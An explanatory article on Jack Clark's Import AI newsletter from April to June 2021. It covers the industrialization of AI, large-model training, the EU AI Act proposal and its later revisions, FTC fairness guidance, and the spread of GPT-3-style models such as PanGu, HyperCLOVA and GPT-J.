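# Import AI, April to June 2021: the EU AI Act proposal, Wu Dao 2.0 and the launch of Anthropic

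## Import AI in spring 2021 and its account of AI becoming an industry

Import AI is a weekly newsletter in which Jack Clark summarises new research and policy on artificial intelligence (AI). Clark had been a technology journalist and then policy director of the AI company OpenAI, and in spring 2021 he told readers that he had co-founded a company called Anthropic. The thirteen issues from 5 April to 28 June 2021, numbers 243 to 255, reported that the European Commission had proposed the first broad law on AI, that a state-backed laboratory in Beijing had announced a model with 1.75 trillion parameters, and that groups in several countries were building their own versions of OpenAI's language model GPT-3. Clark had argued for some years that AI was changing from a craft into an industry, and he saw much of this news as evidence for that claim.

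An issue usually has five to seven items. Each has a headline and a one-line tease, followed by a few paragraphs in which Clark summarises a paper or an event. Most items end with a passage headed "Why this matters", where he gives his own view. *Import AI 249* (Clark, 2021), published on 17 May, is typical. It covered a dataset of 14 million program submissions that IBM had released for training code-writing systems, an audit of a collection of online books used to train GPT-3, and a bill by two US senators to fund AI safety research and bring more AI talent into government. Clark commented on the bill that companies had a huge capacity to build AI while government had very little, which he called "not a long-term stable equilibrium". The issue ended, as every issue does, with a short story by Clark, this one written as a survey paper about drones that search for missing children.

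The OECD's *Jack Clark*, a speaker page from about 2022, gives the newsletter's readership as more than 25,000. Clark now claims 70,000 readers a week on his own site, and the newsletter was still running in much the same form in 2026 (*Import AI 457*). He says he aims to make a fast-moving technical world "legible" to many people. The summaries are short and rely on the researchers' own accounts of their results, which are often more mixed in the papers than the headlines suggest.

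### Parameters, tokens and GPT-3

Nearly all the systems in these issues are neural networks. A neural network takes numbers that represent an image or a piece of text and puts them through a long series of multiplications and additions with its own numbers, called parameters. The result is an answer, such as a probability for each possible next word. The parameters start out random. Training runs examples through the network, measures how far each answer is from the right one, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error.

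Language models train on text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. GPT-2, from 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters, so the count rose more than a hundredfold in about a year. In 2021 people usually compared models by parameter count. This is reasonable for models like GPT-3, which use every parameter on every token, because the count tracks both the memory and the arithmetic they need. The count does not reliably track both in other designs, such as the 12-trillion-parameter system that Clark reported in April.

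### What Clark meant by industrialization

Clark calls the change "the industrialization of AI". When he used the phrase in May 2021, he referred readers to issue 182 of *Import AI*, from January 2020, where he had traced its first mention to issue 115. In issue 182, Clark (2020) defined it as AI's passage from an "artisanal, craftsperson-based profession" to a repeatable, professional one. He attributed it to better tools and growing investment in the expensive inputs, data and computing power. His example of better tools was the software for building neural networks. Individuals and graduate students had written the early packages, such as Theano, which companies had since replaced with TensorFlow and PyTorch.

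He also took the word "industrial" more seriously than the executives who talked of a fourth industrial revolution. The first industrial revolution brought the Luddites, populist anger and a concentration of political power among the owners of capital, and he expected AI to bring at least as much upheaval. Later, in spring 2021, he added regulation to the list.

The definition combines capital and repeatability, but an activity can absorb a great deal of capital while remaining a craft, as cathedral building did. Clark's evidence from spring 2021 is strong on capital but much patchier on repeatability.

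### Facebook's recommendation models

Recommendation models choose which advertisements, posts and stories a user sees. Clark reported in *Import AI 245* that the models Facebook ran in production had between 95 billion and 12 trillion parameters. The largest was nearly seventy times the size of GPT-3, though Clark warned that the comparison was unfair.

The paper behind the item, *Software-Hardware Co-design for Fast and Scalable Training of Deep Learning Recommendation Models* (Mudigere, Hao and colleagues, 2021), explains that a recommendation model keeps most of its parameters in lookup tables. A table has a row for each user, post or page, and the row holds a list of numbers describing it. To score one post for one user, the system fetches only the few rows that apply, combines them and passes the result through a fairly small network. Facebook's 12-trillion-parameter model has only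 a few tables, but they have about ten billion rows of 256 numbers each. It needs about 5 million arithmetic operations per example. A sister model with 793 billion parameters needs 638 million, and GPT-3 needs hundreds of billions for a single token.

Clark also highlighted a 40-fold improvement in training time, which he credited to a long list of engineering refinements. Mudigere and colleagues measured that gain on the 793-billion-parameter model by comparing 128 graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips on which most AI training runs) with an older system of ordinary processors, in which 45 machines stored parameters and 15 did the training. The older system could not grow further without making the model worse. Once the new cluster was running, the engineers spread the tables more evenly, stored numbers at half the precision and used larger batches of examples, which raised throughput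 from under 700,000 examples a second to as many as 1.5 million. This tuning roughly doubled the speed, and the rest of the gain came with the new machines and the software Facebook had written for them.

The problem with the 12-trillion-parameter model was instead its size. At four bytes for each parameter, and four more for the record that the training procedure keeps of it, the model takes up 96 terabytes. The engineers halved the precision and kept one record per table row instead of one per parameter. That reduced the total to 24 terabytes, which just fit on their 16 machines.

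All this is good evidence for industrialization in the sense of capital. No other AI application took up more of Facebook's data centres, and the company redesigned both software and hardware around it. A month later, in *Import AI 250*, Clark (2021) described a chip that researchers at Harvard and Facebook had designed and simulated for running recommenders. He predicted a "boom era for specialized chips" and listed Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Huawei and Alibaba among the companies with their own chip design teams. Work on both chips and training systems continued. *Scalable Machine Learning Training Infrastructure for Online Ads Recommendation and Auction Scoring* (2025), a paper by Google engineers, cites a 2023 paper on the first chip that Meta, Facebook's parent company, made for its recommenders. It also cites a 2022 system for training recommenders of up to 100 trillion parameters,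 eight times the size of Facebook's largest in 2021.

### Splitting one model across thousands of chips

In the same April issue, Clark reached a different verdict on language models. Researchers at Microsoft, NVIDIA and Stanford had worked out how to train a one-trillion-parameter model. The details of their work support his description of scaling as "an artisanal science right now", with industrial processes yet to arrive.

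A trillion-parameter model is far too big for one chip. Each parameter takes about 16 bytes of memory during training, which hold the parameter itself, its latest correction, and the running averages used to steady the training steps. A trillion parameters therefore need 16 terabytes. The largest version of NVIDIA's A100, the leading training GPU of the day, held 80 gigabytes, so the model would fill 200 of them even without any intermediate results. Training on one chip would also take too long. Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues (2021) estimated in *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* that one GPU of the previous generation would take 288 years to train even GPT-3.

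Their answer combines three ways of dividing the work.

- Data parallelism gives each group of GPUs a full copy of the model and a different share of the examples. The groups then pool their corrections so that all copies stay identical. The method is simple, but each group must have room for the whole model, and there can never be more copies than examples in a batch.
- Tensor parallelism divides the arithmetic inside each layer of the network. A layer mostly multiplies large grids of numbers. Where two multiplications follow one another, Narayanan and colleagues cut the first grid by columns and the second by rows, so that each GPU can carry its share through both steps and the GPUs add up their results only at the end. They still have to exchange results four times per layer, twice on the way forward and twice on the way back. Inside a server of eight GPUs the links are fast enough for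 this. Between servers they are not, and tensor parallelism alone stops working well at about 20 billion parameters.
- Pipeline parallelism gives successive layers to successive servers, like stations on an assembly line. The batch goes through in small pieces, or microbatches. Traffic is light, since each station only hands its output to the next, but stations stand idle while the line fills and again while it empties.

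With p stations and m microbatches, the idle time equals (p − 1)/m of the time the work would ideally take. The researchers spread the trillion-parameter model's 128 layers over 64 stations of eight GPUs, so one copy of the model took 512 GPUs and six copies used all 3,072. They fed in 3,072 sequences of text at a time, or 512 per copy. If each microbatch is a single sequence, the idle time is 63/512, or about 12 percent. The paper's new technique gives each station several smaller blocks of layers from different parts of the network instead of one large block. With two blocks per station, the idle time halves to about 6 percent, but the traffic between stations doubles.

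Narayanan and colleagues measured 163 trillion operations a second on each GPU, 52 percent of the chip's theoretical peak, and 502 quadrillion a second across the cluster. They estimated training time by counting eight operations per parameter per token. Training a trillion-parameter model on an assumed 450 billion tokens would take about 3.6 × 10^24 operations, or 84 days on the cluster. GPT-3 would take 34 days on 1,024 GPUs. The 84-day figure is extrapolated from the measured speed, and the researchers did not produce a finished trillion-parameter model.

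The craft shows in the choice of settings. A poor combination of tensor and pipeline parallelism could halve the speed on the same machines, and the size of the microbatches alone could change it by 15 percent. The researchers had no program that searched for the best arrangement, but they offered rules of thumb, such as using tensor parallelism up to the number of GPUs in a server and pipeline parallelism beyond it. They also released their software, which is one way to make a craft repeatable. Three years later, it was the standard for others to beat. *MegaScale* (2024) describes language-model training on up to 12,288 GPUs, four times the 2021 cluster, at speeds up to 1.34 times those of the Megatron-LM software. Clark was still using his phrase that year, for a reported plan by Microsoft and OpenAI to build a supercomputer for about $100 billion.

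### A hundred million faces, and a few scorpions

The item that Clark himself labelled industrialization was about surveillance. In *Import AI 251*, he introduced a paper from the Chinese company Alibaba and several universities on training face recognition systems on the faces of 10 million to 100 million different people. He saw it as a case of people putting "vast amounts of brain and compute power" into perfecting their tools.

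The difficulty is in the last layer of the network. A face recognition system turns each photograph into a short list of numbers, usually 512, so that two pictures of the same person give similar lists. During training, the last layer holds a reference list for every person in the dataset, and the system compares each photograph's list with all of them. With 100 million people and 512 numbers for each, that layer alone has about 51 billion parameters. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *An Efficient Training Approach for Very Large Scale Face Recognition*, found that a GPU with 32 gigabytes of memory could hold the layer for only about 6 million people.

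Wang and colleagues replaced the full layer with a pool of fixed size. A second copy of the network, which changes more slowly than the first, produces new reference lists for the people in each batch, and these replace the oldest entries in the pool. If the person in a photograph is in the pool, training proceeds as usual. If not, training only makes the photograph's list less similar to those in the pool. Part of each batch consists of pairs of pictures of the same person, so that enough photographs have a match. The size of the pool does not depend on how many people the dataset contains, and Wang and colleagues reported accuracy comparable to the full layer at higher speed and lower cost.

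Clark concluded that Alibaba wanted to deploy recognition at the scale of 100 million people. The paper gives this some indirect support. The largest public dataset at the time covered about 4 million people, and the researchers tested partly on private data, so someone evidently had a use for methods that went well beyond the public datasets. But the paper describes a way to train with fewer resources, and the deployment plan is Clark's inference.

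A more modest project gave better evidence of repeatability. In *Import AI 252*, Clark described researchers in Argentina who built a detector to tell dangerous scorpions from harmless ones. They took two freely available vision models, paid a commercial service to expand their set of pictures, and reached accuracies of 88 and 91 percent. Clark was surprised by how little adapting the models needed. Nobody on the project needed a craftsman's skill with neural networks, which is close to what he had meant in 2020 by a repeatable profession.

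### Does scale pay?

Companies spend this kind of money because they expect bigger models to be better. Clark shared that expectation. He wrote in April that complicated capabilities sometimes seem to emerge as models grow, and in the following weeks he reported two results from Google in support.

One was in speech recognition, where training a single model on many languages tends to help the languages with little data and hurt those with plenty, because they compete for the same parameters. Clark wrote in *Import AI 248* that Google had overcome this problem with scale. In *Scaling End-to-End Models for Large-Scale Multilingual ASR*, Li, Pang and colleagues (2021) trained models on 359,200 hours of speech in 15 languages and compared them by word error rate, roughly the share of words a system gets wrong, averaged over the languages.

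| System | Parameters | Average word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Separate model for each language | about 140 million each | 9.29% |
| Shared model | 220 million | 9.43% |
| Shared model | 500 million | 9.26% |
| Shared model | 1 billion | 9.07% |
| Shared model | 10 billion | 9.04% |

Clark highlighted that the 1-billion-parameter model reached the accuracy of the 500-million one in 34 percent of the training time, measured in days of chip use. A bigger model can thus be cheaper to train to a given accuracy, which is a strong commercial argument for size. The 1-billion-parameter model also replaced fifteen separate models that together had 2.1 billion parameters. In the last row of the table, a model with ten times the parameters gained only 0.03 percentage points, which Li and colleagues called marginal, and they found this model too slow to take further on the hardware they had.

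The other result was in vision. *Scaling Vision Transformers* (Zhai, Kolesnikov and colleagues, 2021) describes an image model with 2 billion parameters, tested on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The model's first guess was right 90.45 percent of the time, a record in June 2021. With only ten labelled examples per category, it reached 84.86 percent. In *Import AI 253*, Clark was more interested in the second figure, because ten examples per category is about 1 percent of what ImageNet systems normally train on. He took it as a sign that large networks learn more efficiently. They do on the new task, but this model had already trained on about 3 billion images, which took resources few organisations had. The result therefore fits his account of AI becoming an industry better than the idea of efficient learning.

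Clark gave space to the opposing view as well. In *Import AI 247* he summarised *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021) by Melanie Mitchell, a researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, who argued that her field's optimism rested on four fallacies:

- that progress on narrow tasks lies on a continuum with general intelligence;
- that what is easy for people will be easy for machines, and what is hard for people hard for them;
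- that words such as "goal" and "understands" describe what a program does, when they may only flatter it;
- that intelligence is all in the brain, so that a machine could have it without a body.

The first of these bears directly on the Google results. A lower error rate in speech and a record on ImageNet show that scale helps with those two tasks. Concluding that it leads to general intelligence requires a further argument, which neither paper contains. The industrialization of AI does not depend on that argument. Facebook's recommenders earned money in 2021 without understanding anything they recommended, and Mitchell's case does not challenge that business.

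Clark objected only to the fourth point, which he thought her weakest. He argued that a body need not be physical, because one can put a program into a simulated world, give it the means to act there and let it discover the limits of its own form. He granted that having a body gives rise to different kinds of intelligence. His reply counters the claim that software can never be embodied, but it is a weaker defense of the systems he had been using to show the benefits of scale. The speech model, the image model and GPT-3 all learned from fixed collections of recordings, pictures and text, and none of them had a physical or simulated body.

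## The European Commission's proposal and the problem of measuring AI systems

Clark expected regulation to follow once AI became an industry, and a large example came on 21 April 2021, when the European Commission, which drafts the EU's laws, published a proposal for a regulation on AI, numbered COM(2021) 206. *The European Commission's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), a brief from Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), calls the approach a hybrid because it combines a broad definition of AI with a list of particular uses. The definition included machine learning, logic-based programs and even ordinary statistical methods. The list mattered more than the definition, because the duties in the proposal depended on what a system was for.

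### Four levels of risk

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021) sorts uses of AI into unacceptable, high, limited and minimal risk. Most software, such as spam filters and video games, would count as minimal risk and face no new duties.

The Commission wanted to ban four practices outright. As Taylor Wessing's *Prohibited practices under the draft AI Act*, a law firm's commentary, points out, two of the bans dealt with manipulation and chiefly concerned private companies, while the other two concerned the state:

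- influencing people through techniques they cannot consciously notice, in a way likely to cause physical or psychological harm;
- exploiting the age or disability of a group of people, with the same kind of harm;
- social scoring by public authorities, where a poor score leads to disproportionate treatment or to trouble in an unrelated part of life;
- real-time remote biometric identification by the police in public places, which in practice means live face recognition, with exceptions.

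A system could count as high-risk in two ways. The first was to serve as a safety component of a product, such as a medical device, lift or toy, that already needed an outside inspection before sale under product safety law. The second was to have a use listed in Annex III of the proposal, which covered eight areas: biometric identification, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and welfare benefits, policing, migration, and the courts. Classification depended on the system's "intended purpose", meaning the use the maker gave in its instructions and sales material. The Commission could later add uses within the eight areas on its own authority, but adding a ninth area would require new legislation.

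For limited-risk systems, the proposal required only disclosure. People would have to be told that they were talking to a chatbot, that a system was reading their emotions, or that a realistic video was fake.

### A CV-screening tool under the proposal

Suppose a software company sells a tool that reads job applications and ranks the applicants. Annex III names systems for screening or filtering applications, so the tool is high-risk. The proposal calls the company the "provider" and the employer who buys the tool the "user".

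The provider's first problem is data, because the tool has probably learned from old applications and recruiters' decisions about them. If those recruiters favoured men, a tool that accurately predicts their decisions has learned that preference. The proposal required providers to examine their data for bias and to use training and test data that was relevant, representative, free of errors and complete. Checking for ethnic bias is harder, because the provider needs to know the applicants' ethnicity and EU privacy law restricts the use of such data. The proposal therefore let providers of high-risk systems process it where this was strictly necessary to find and correct bias.

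Before selling the tool, the provider must also write technical documentation covering its design, data, test results and known limits. The tool must keep automatic logs. The instructions for the employer must include the tool's accuracy and how well it performs on the people it will rank. The provider must design the tool so that a recruiter can understand its limits, overrule it and switch it off, and must guard against automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output too readily.

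The provider then checks the tool against all these requirements in a conformity assessment. For a CV-screening tool, the provider does this without an outside inspector. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric identification could require one. The provider signs a declaration, puts the CE mark (also used on toys) on the product, and enters the tool in a public EU database. After the sale, it must keep collecting information on how the tool performs and report serious incidents within 15 days. A substantial change to the tool requires a new assessment.

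The employer has lighter duties, mainly to follow the instructions, monitor the tool and keep the logs. The 2021 text gave the job applicant very little. She had to be told if she was being interviewed by a chatbot, but nobody had to tell her that software had ranked her CV. The version that became law in 2024 requires employers to tell her about the ranking and gives her a right to an explanation if it contributes to a decision with serious effects on her.

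JD Supra's *Proposed AI Regulation*, a legal briefing, gives the maximum fine under the proposal as €30 million or 6 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, for banned practices and for breaches of the data rules. A provider with poor training data could therefore face the same maximum fine as a government contractor that built a social scoring system. Other breaches could bring fines of up to €20 million or 4 percent of turnover. The EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), caps fines at 4 percent even for the worst offences.

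### The exceptions for the police

The main criticism in 2021 was that the ban on live face recognition had too many exceptions. Stanford HAI reported that some organisations objected to the exceptions for public security, while others thought the proposal did too little for European innovation. The police could use live recognition to search for particular victims of crime, including missing children, to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in any of 32 categories of crime that carried a maximum sentence of at least three years. They needed approval from a judge or an independent authority, but in an urgent case they could request it after they had started. The ban also did not cover searches of recorded footage, which the proposal treated as high-risk.

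The Commission explained its reasoning in the recitals, the paragraphs before the articles. It accepted that live recognition can make much of the population feel under constant surveillance and discourage people from joining demonstrations, but held that the public interest outweighs those risks in a few narrowly defined situations. Each member state could decline to allow any of the exceptions.

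This argument's weakness is that the cameras, software and database have to be in place before a child goes missing. A city that installs them for exceptional cases could also use them for general surveillance, and only procedural rules prevent it. In June 2021 the EU's data protection authorities called for a general ban on recognising people in public places by their faces, gait or other features, but the final law keeps all three exceptions. It shortens the list of crimes to 16, requires that they carry a maximum sentence of at least four years, and requires a prior assessment of the effect on fundamental rights.

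### Clark's chicken and egg

In *Import AI 246*, Clark gave the proposal three paragraphs under the line "AI industrialization begets AI regulation". He focused on the duties for high-risk systems and did not discuss the bans or policing. Those duties assumed that such systems could be measured, and he doubted that anyone knew how to do it. He asked what a fair and balanced dataset would look like in practice. He called this "a chicken and egg problem", since companies would need good measures to obey the law, and those measures were underdeveloped. He thought the law might help by giving companies, universities and governments a reason to invest in measurement.

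The provider of the CV-screening tool has to state how accurate the tool is, but accuracy is hard to define here. If the tool is measured against past recruiters' decisions, it scores well by repeating their mistakes. Job performance is another possible standard, but the employer has that information only for the people it hired, so nobody can find out whether the tool was wrong about those it rejected. The proposal required an "appropriate" level of accuracy and left the rest to technical standards.

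Clark thought the question of who gets to define the measures was worth billions of dollars. Under the proposal, the people who write those standards define them. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, one that the EU has requested and officially recognised, can presume that it has met the matching legal requirement. In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards organisations, to write standards for high-risk AI. Experts, many of them from companies, draft the texts in committee. Clark was right that this work carries power, because a committee that chooses the test for bias in hiring software decides in practice which hiring software is lawful.

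The committees have been slow to use that power. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline last updated in October 2026, they missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first harmonised standard in October 2026, while the rest were still in development. It covers quality management, or how a provider should organise its work. That order fits Clark's diagnosis, because describing good procedure is easier than agreeing on a numerical measure of fairness.

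### The Digital Omnibus

The EU had planned to apply most high-risk rules from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, because the standards were still missing, the Commission proposed postponing the rules through a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The rules for Annex III uses would apply six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other guidance were available, and the rules for AI in regulated products would apply twelve months after. The proposal also set final dates by which the rules would apply even without the standards.

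Parliament and the member states rejected the movable start date and kept the final dates. These are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as the CV-screening tool and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*. Parliament approved the text on 16 June 2026 and the Council approved it on 29 June, according to datenrecht.ch's *Digital Omnibus on AI auch im Rat verabschiedet* (2026). The amendments took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline.

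Denmark's standards organisation, Danish Standards, says in its notice *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* that the delay is meant to ensure companies have standards and guidelines before the requirements apply. But Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act itself demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes are "more cosmetic than real". If the requirements are at fault, they will still be too demanding in 2028, even for companies that are better prepared.

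Clark's hope about incentives has been partly met. The law led people to work on measurement, and without it the standards committees would have had much less reason to write tests for high-risk AI. But this kind of incentive depends on a deadline, and the EU postponed its deadline when the measures were not ready. The new dates do not depend on the standards, so companies may still face the requirements in December 2027 before the standards are ready.

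### Fair datasets and the Federal Trade Commission

Two days before the Commission's proposal, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, published a blog post by one of its attorneys, Elisa Jillson, on truth, fairness and equity in companies' use of AI. Clark covered it in the same issue. Jillson wrote that data with gaps for certain populations could make a model unfair to legally protected groups. She advised companies to test for discrimination by race and sex, document where their data came from and be honest about what a model can do. In an example similar to the CV-screening tool, she wrote that a developer that promised "100% unbiased hiring decisions" from a system trained on data that lacked diversity might be deceiving its customers, and the FTC could take it to court.

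Clark's first objection was that large networks learn protected traits even when nobody wants them to. He cited a recent analysis that found units responding to particular religions, ages and genders in a model trained on images and text. Removing an applicant's sex from a form does not help if a network can infer it from her school, her hobbies or a gap in her employment. His second objection was that the FTC wrongly presumed fair, balanced datasets exist, when one always has to ask for whom a dataset is fair. He thought that to enforce its advice, the agency would have to invent metrics for the diversity of datasets, which it was badly placed to do.

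A small calculation supports the second objection. Take two groups of 100 applicants, with 50 qualified people in the first and 25 in the second. A perfect tool passes every qualified applicant and no one else. It treats all qualified applicants alike, but it passes half of the first group and a quarter of the second. Since 1978, US regulators have used a rule of thumb that a group's selection rate should be at least four-fifths of the highest group's rate. The perfect tool fails that test by a wide margin, and it can pass only by rejecting qualified people in the first group or accepting unqualified people in the second. Even if we know who is qualified, as this example assumes, more data will not settle which kind of fairness to prefer.

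The four-fifths rule also counts against Clark. For decades, officials had used a crude metric based on decisions, ignoring the dataset behind them. The FTC would not need a theory of fair data in its hiring example either, because it only has to show that a company made a promise without evidence. It brought almost exactly that case in December 2024 against IntelliVision, which had advertised its face recognition software as free of racial and gender bias. A year earlier, it had barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using face recognition for surveillance. The FTC accused Rite Aid of failing to test the system's accuracy and of wrongly flagging customers as shoplifters, more often in mainly Black and Asian areas.

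Clark's objection was a bigger problem for the European text, which made data quality a legal requirement in itself. Before adopting the AI Act in 2024, the EU's legislators weakened this requirement, so that data had only to be "sufficiently" representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete. They also moved breaches of the data rules out of the top tier of fines.

| | Proposal, 2021 | AI Act, 2024 | After the Omnibus, 2026 |
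|---|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | 4 | 8 | 9 |
| Training data for high-risk systems | free of errors and complete | free of errors and complete as far as possible | unchanged |
| Maximum fine for poor training data | 6% of turnover | 3% of turnover | unchanged |
| Rules for a CV-screening tool apply | two years after entry into force | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| General-purpose models | no separate rules | a separate chapter | unchanged, with wider powers for the EU's AI Office |

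The ninth ban, added by the Omnibus, covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. It has applied since 2 December 2026. *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick, notes that the Omnibus also widens the legal basis for using personal data to detect bias. This removes one obstacle to measurement, because more companies may now collect the information they need to compare groups, though they still have to choose what to compare.

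### Systems with no fixed purpose

Measuring an AI system requires some agreement on what kind of system it is, and Clark was also working on that. In May he told readers that he co-chaired a project to classify AI systems at the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies that advises governments on policy. After a year and a half, the group had a draft report and a survey that let people try the scheme on real systems. Clark urged employees of large technology companies to answer anonymously and not leave the matter to their lobbyists. He argued that making AI systems easier for policymakers to understand would lead to better rules. He added that even readers who opposed all regulation should want some public knowledge about AI that companies had not defined.

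The OECD published the finished framework in February 2022. It describes a system by the people it affects, its economic setting, its data, its model and its task. An official could use it to record that the CV-screening tool ranks people for jobs, learns from personal data and leaves the final choice to a recruiter. This helps in comparing systems, but the framework provides no way to find out how often the tool is wrong or about whom, so it leaves the harder question Clark had raised in April unanswered. The framework is voluntary, and the EU kept its own risk classes. The OECD had more influence on the Act through its definition of an AI system, which it revised in 2023 and which the Act closely follows.

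The Commission's proposal classified systems by intended purpose, which left a gap for models like GPT-3 that have no particular purpose. The same model can write a poem, summarise a contract or rank CVs. Under the 2021 text, a company that turned such a model into a CV-screening tool would have the duties of a provider, while the company that had trained it, and knew what was in the data, might have none. Clark did not mention this gap, though his newsletter covered many such models that spring.

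According to the European Parliament, it and the Council filled the gap during negotiations by adding a chapter on general-purpose models such as OpenAI's GPT series and Google's Gemini. The chapter has applied since August 2025 and requires developers to document their models, give information to the companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties, including safety evaluations and incident reports. The Act presumes such risk when training has used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The trillion-parameter model whose training requirements Microsoft, NVIDIA and Stanford researchers had estimated in April 2021 would have needed about a third of that.

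The threshold is a consequence of the shortage that Clark described. Legislators wanted to single out the models with the most dangerous capabilities but had no accepted way to measure those capabilities, so they used the number of training operations, which developers can count. That number is a poor guide to a model's behaviour, and a better training method can produce the same abilities with fewer operations. The chapter also requires developers of the largest models to evaluate them, and it allows the Commission to designate a model that falls below the threshold. But the evaluation methods are unsettled here too. As of October 2026 the Commission had not even requested harmonised standards for general-purpose models. It refers developers to a voluntary code of practice, but following the code does not give them the presumption of compliance that following harmonised standards would.

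### Did other countries copy the rules?

Clark thought the European rules would probably become a template for other countries, as the GDPR had for privacy. A few countries have since followed. In December 2024 South Korea passed a law that requires special measures, including risk management and human oversight, for "high-impact" AI in areas such as health care, lending and recruitment. That month Brazil's Senate approved a bill that classifies AI systems by level of risk, and Vietnam adopted a similar law a year later.

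Other governments considered the EU's approach but chose different ones. Canada's government introduced a bill on high-impact systems in 2022, but it lapsed in January 2025 when Parliament's session ended. Japan's law of May 2025 promotes AI and contains no fines. China regulates by type of service, with separate rules for recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI. The United States has no general federal law on AI.

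A law can also spread without other countries copying it. The AI Act applies to foreign companies that sell in the EU, and to some whose systems produce results for use there, so an American maker of hiring software may have to meet European requirements without any action by Congress. No one can observe how far such companies will change their products elsewhere until the high-risk rules apply.

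The countries that did follow the EU were more willing to adopt its categories than its penalties. South Korea's maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any. South Korea's law took effect in January 2026, so its duties for recruitment software began almost two years before the EU now plans to apply its own.

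## Wu Dao 2.0 and the spread of GPT-3-style models

On 31 May 2021, a year after OpenAI announced GPT-3, Clark listed similar projects in China, South Korea, Russia and France, and one by a volunteer group called EleutherAI. He called the pattern "generative model diffusion". The next day, a laboratory in Beijing announced Wu Dao 2.0, which had ten times as many parameters as GPT-3.

### PanGu and HyperCLOVA

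Clark covered PanGu-α in *Import AI 247* under the headline "Finally, China trains its own GPT3". Huawei and several Chinese partners had described the model in April, and its largest version has 207 billion parameters. Clark noted that the researchers had collected 1.1 terabytes of Chinese text, about twice GPT-3's 570 gigabytes, but had trained on far fewer tokens. He added that they had used Huawei's own Ascend chips and software, which he called an example of "chiplomacy".

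PanGu-α had a short training run. *PanGu-α* (Zeng, Ren and colleagues, 2021) lists a schedule that works out at about 400 billion tokens. The team stopped at 40 billion, compared with 300 billion for GPT-3, according to *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape* (Ding and Xiao, 2023), a study of 26 Chinese models. Partway through, the team had moved half of its 2,048 chips to other experiments. The model was still improving when training ended, and Zeng and colleagues called it "still under-trained".

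Clark also wrote that PanGu did "extraordinarily well" on Chinese benchmarks, but those results came from smaller versions with 2.6 billion and 13 billion parameters. For the largest version, Zeng and colleagues gave samples of its writing and a measure of how well it predicted unseen text, on which it beat the smaller two. Huawei had shown that it could run a model of GPT-3's size on its own hardware, a considerable feat of engineering, but it had not shown that the model was as good as GPT-3.

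HyperCLOVA, from the South Korean search company Naver, followed in late May with 204 billion parameters. Naver said its training data contained 6,500 times as much Korean as GPT-3's, VentureBeat reported. Clark wanted technical details before judging whether the two models were comparable. Naver's researchers published some details in September, in *What Changes Can Large-scale Language Models Bring?* (2021), but for a version with 82 billion parameters.

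Naver said in a press release that it had "secured AI sovereignty", according to Google's translation. Clark argued that this idea appeals to nations because generative models "reflect and magnify the data they're trained on", and nations care how the models represent their culture. About 93 percent of the words in GPT-3's training data were English. A week later, Clark made the same argument about a new billion-word collection of Danish text, writing that in AI "data does equate to representation". He expected more groups to train Danish models.

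PanGu's training data complicate this argument. Zeng and colleagues started with nearly 80 terabytes of raw text. They removed web pages that were less than 60 percent Chinese or that contained more than three terms from a list of 724 "sensitive words". They also converted traditional characters, which are used in Taiwan and Hong Kong, into the simplified characters used on the mainland. A model trained on the result reflects Chinese culture as the compilers edited it, so a national model can leave out part of the nation's own writing.

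Developers also had simpler reasons to build these models. OpenAI did not offer GPT-3 in China, and Ding and Xiao found that this made Chinese observers fear their country would miss out on the technology. Naver planned to use its model in its search engine. Some experts quoted by VentureBeat saw such models mainly as prestige projects that scaled up existing techniques.

### GPT-J and the case for releasing models

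EleutherAI began in July 2020 as a chat server for people who wanted to replicate GPT-3 in the open. In June 2021 it released GPT-J-6B, a model with 6 billion parameters that anyone could download. EleutherAI had trained the model on 400 billion tokens, and it performed about as well as Curie, one of the smaller versions of GPT-3. Clark saw the release as a sign of "the multi-polar AI world we're heading into", in which more and more actors choose their own strategies for developing and spreading AI.

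Google had supplied computing power for the project, and Clark found it "quite mysterious" that the company did so without really acknowledging it. He asked whether Google's official policy was that language models should proliferate on the open internet. The model's documentation, Wang and Komatsuzaki's *GPT-J-6B* (2021), thanks Google for computing through the TPU Research Cloud, a programme that gives outside researchers access to Google's AI chips. GPT-J may therefore have come from an ordinary research grant rather than any policy on open models. Clark's question still matters, because funding such work through a general programme affects who gets the technology whether or not the company has a policy.

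EleutherAI, by contrast, had published its reasons, and Clark gave it credit for that, though he disagreed with some of them. EleutherAI argued that safety researchers need access to the inside of large models because some abilities appear only at scale. It also argued that models the size of GPT-3 were safe enough to study, since GPT-3 had already been in use without catastrophe. The group said it would not release a model of unprecedented size, such as one with a quadrillion parameters, because nobody could know what it might do.

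Its second argument was that secrecy had already failed. It estimated that more than 99 percent of the damage from GPT-3 was done when OpenAI published the paper, which showed that a simple method worked. The group named PanGu, HyperCLOVA and Wu Dao 2.0 as evidence that others could build similar models. It also argued that online manipulation predated language models and that restricting them would not solve it, and compared the models to "Photoshop for text".

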